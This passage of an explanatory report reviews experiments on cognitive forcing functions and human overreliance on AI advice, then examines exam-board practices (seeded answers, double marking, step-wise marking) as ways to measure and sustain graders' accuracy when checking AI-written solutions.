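A grader who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested having people answer first, along with two other ways of making them think, which they call cognitive forcing functions. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

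Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose first and could then change their minds, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. Across the other three designs, people followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the three designs prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy.

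The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so answering first may work no better than a delay. Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. When the AI was right, people's calculated accuracy was about 67% with forcing and 72% without. Because the AI was usually right, that small loss nearly cancelled the larger gain when it was wrong.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but not significantly. People who gave higher liking and trust ratings tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is better evidence that comfort and accuracy conflict.

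The effect of forcing may also depend on the person. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly at the whole task of finding and replacing the ingredient, though others improved by a similar amount at finding it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people's judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

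Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two difficult questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the contents of two jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice came in four versions: unmodified, with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or as an argument that never stated the answer. Half of the advice on the law school questions was wrong. The table covers the cases where it contradicted the person's first answer. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

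| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Answer not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

All three changes reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but highlighting and the unstated answer also reduced acceptance of right advice. Only the reminder significantly improved people's ability to tell the two apart. That result may be luck, since it had a p-value of 0.04 and was one of 12 similar tests. It also rests on two questions, and the reminder had no such effect on the jar estimates. Graders who see the same reminder every day would probably stop noticing it.

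Everyone in the trial answered first, so it cannot show whether answering first helps. Doing so is not enough, though, since people still abandoned their own answer for wrong advice 56% of the time. Their first answers to the law school questions were right only 36% of the time, so they had little reason to trust themselves.

For a grader of AI solutions, the main drawback of working out a full answer is that it takes as long as solving the problem, which removes most of the reason for reading a justification. A rough estimate would be quicker. In the tiled-floor problem, a grader who pictured 200 six-inch tiles and guessed "under 100 square feet" would have a reason to doubt the AI's answer of 600. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Bo and colleagues tested such estimates as a way to check written solutions.

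### Seeding a batch with known errors

To test whether examiners are still marking accurately, exam boards give them some work that already has an agreed mark. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes how this works in England. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some answers and agree on a mark for each. These "seeds" then make up about 5% of an examiner's work, and the examiner doesn't know which they are.

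Examiners can carry on marking if their marks are close enough to the agreed ones. If the marks are too far off, the board may retrain the examiner or stop them from marking. It may also check and correct their earlier marking, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from the exams regulator, Ofqual. In 2015, examiners gave exactly the agreed mark to about 95% of physics seeds (answers with agreed marks), as calculated from Rhead and colleagues' data, though most physics questions carry few marks.

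The same method could test a grader of AI answers. Suppose an organiser puts 20 justifications with known errors into a batch of 400, and the grader catches 14. The estimated detection rate, p, is 14/20, or 70%. With n seeds and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a grader catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 48% to 85%, so they could be missing about half of the errors or only about one in seven. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to 60–78%, but if 5% of justifications are seeded, that requires a batch of 2,000.

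The organiser can also use the result to estimate how many real errors the grader missed. For example, the grader's flags might lead to 7 confirmed errors among the other 380 items. If the grader also catches 70% of real errors, there were probably about 10, so about 3 remain. The ends of the interval give a range of one to eight remaining errors, and chance variation in the 7 adds further uncertainty.

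Twenty seeds are enough to identify a grader who has nearly stopped reading, but not one who has become somewhat less careful. The table shows how often different graders would be stopped under a rule that they must catch at least 10.

| Grader's true detection rate | Chance of being stopped |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 20% | Over 99% |

The organiser would need about 90 seeds before the change and 90 after it to reliably detect a fall from 70% to 50%. The seeds should also include correct justifications, because a grader who flags everything would catch all 20 errors.

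Reading the 20 seeds adds only 20 minutes if each takes a minute. Preparing them takes more work, since someone has to make or find the errors, confirm them and keep replacing them. Rhead and colleagues warn that examiners who see a seed again may remember it and the feedback on it.

Seeds could also keep graders alert. If a model is right 98% of the time, 380 of its answers contain about 8 errors. Adding 20 seeded errors raises the batch's error rate from 2% to 7%, which might weaken the prevalence effect. Graders also have more to gain from checking if they know that the batch contains seeds and that missing them has consequences. Both benefits are plausible, but the exam data do not test them.

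The estimate of remaining errors assumes that graders catch seeded errors as often as real ones. An altered number in a tidy solution may be easier to spot than the subtraction the AI left out of the festival problem. If a grader catches 70% of the seeds but only 40% of the model's own errors, the 7 confirmed errors imply that about 10 remain, not the estimated 3.

Seeds made from the model's own mistakes should be more realistic. An organiser can collect these by running the model on similar problems with known answers. For work without known answers, the only mistakes available are those somebody has already caught, which are probably easier to catch than the ones everyone missed. Seeds can also be too hard. Exam boards sometimes choose answers that are difficult to mark, and results on these would understate an examiner's usual accuracy.

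The agreed verdict may be wrong. Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, compared senior examiners' marks on 10,786 seed scripts with the average marks of ordinary examiners. The averages predicted students' results in their other exams slightly better. In science and mathematics, the correlation was 0.793 for the averages and 0.788 for the senior examiners' marks, so a senior examiner's verdict was nearly as good as the average of many others. The verdict on an injected error is even less likely to be wrong, provided that the solution was correct before someone altered it.

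### A second grader

Some exam boards also have two examiners separately mark a random sample of answers, usually the longer ones. Rhead and colleagues describe two ways of deciding the final mark. One awards the higher mark unless the two marks are too far apart, and the other always uses the senior examiner's mark.

With AI answers, the organiser has to decide whether one flag is enough. Take two graders like Grader B in the example of 100 justifications, 10 of them wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the expected results are:

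| | Errors caught | False alarms | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 8 | 9 | 100 minutes |
| Two graders, either flag counts | 9.6 | 17.1 | 200 minutes |
| Two graders, both must flag | 6.4 | 0.9 | 200 minutes |

Accepting a flag from either grader catches 1.6 more errors for 100 more minutes of reading, or about 63 minutes per extra error, compared with 12.5 minutes per error for the first grader. The real time per extra error is probably longer, because two people often miss the same difficult errors. A full second reading makes sense mainly when a missed error would have serious consequences.

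Double marking a sample doesn't require planting errors, but two graders who approve everything without reading will always agree. Planted errors would expose both graders, because they would approve those too.

Knowing about a second grader could even make the first less careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check less when they have less to gain. A grader has less to gain from catching an error if someone else is likely to catch it. An organiser can limit this effect by having a random selection of items marked twice without telling the graders which ones. Benton's results support pooling several examiners' marks, but they do not show how pairs of graders behave when they know about each other.

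### Naming the weakest step

An organiser could require graders to name the weakest step of every justification before approving it. This should direct their attention to the step most likely to be wrong, and it makes approving an unread answer slightly harder. I found no direct test of this.

The experiment closest to this question, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), used AI plans for writing tasks. Each of 214 people reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

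People who named the most critical step accepted faulty work most often, and people who identified an assumption accepted it least often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. The most critical step is not necessarily the weakest, since a plan can depend heavily on a sound step. Imagining what would happen if a step failed is also different from asking whether it has failed.

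A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reversed the order and made identifying an assumption look harmful. It also made people look more accurate on the faulty plans, contrary to the raw results. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the two analyses agree. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak support for either prompt. Participants considered the critical-step prompt more helpful, but preference was again a poor guide to accuracy.

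Naming a step would be more useful with seeds, because the organiser knows where each planted error is. A grader who picks one of six steps without reading will be right only one time in six. Someone who repeatedly names the faulty step but approves the answer sees the problem and needs to be more willing to flag it, while someone who names the wrong steps needs help finding errors. The form should also offer "something is missing", since a grader can't point to an omitted step. Requiring graders to name a step might cause false alarms, because even a correct solution has a weakest step and some graders may talk themselves into rejecting the solution because of it.

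### Marking one step across many solutions

Most on-screen exam marking in England splits scripts by question, so an examiner marks many students' answers to one question before moving on to the next. Rhead and colleagues describe this practice but do not compare its accuracy with that of marking whole scripts. Graders could likewise check the same kind of step in each AI solution before moving on to another kind.

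Checking similar steps together should reduce the time spent recalling rules. A grader who checks 50 area conversions in a row needs to work out only once that a square foot is 144 square inches. The division by 12 in the tiled-floor answer would then stand out. Splitting up the solutions also prevents the impression left by a fluent opening from influencing the verdict on a later step. Crisp's examiners formed similar impressions of a candidate while reading an essay.

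But a grader who sees one step at a time can miss errors in how the steps fit together. The wrong divisor in the cookie solution and the missing subtraction in the festival problem could both pass, because a grader needs the question to spot them. Someone would still have to compare each complete solution with its question, and that reading could use up the time saved.

Exam boards also have thousands of answers to the same question and one marking scheme, whereas AI solutions to unrelated problems may have few steps in common. The method is better suited to repeated work, such as many reports that use the same calculation, or many attempts by a model at one problem. We found no trial comparing it with reading whole AI solutions, so its effect on speed and missed errors is unknown.
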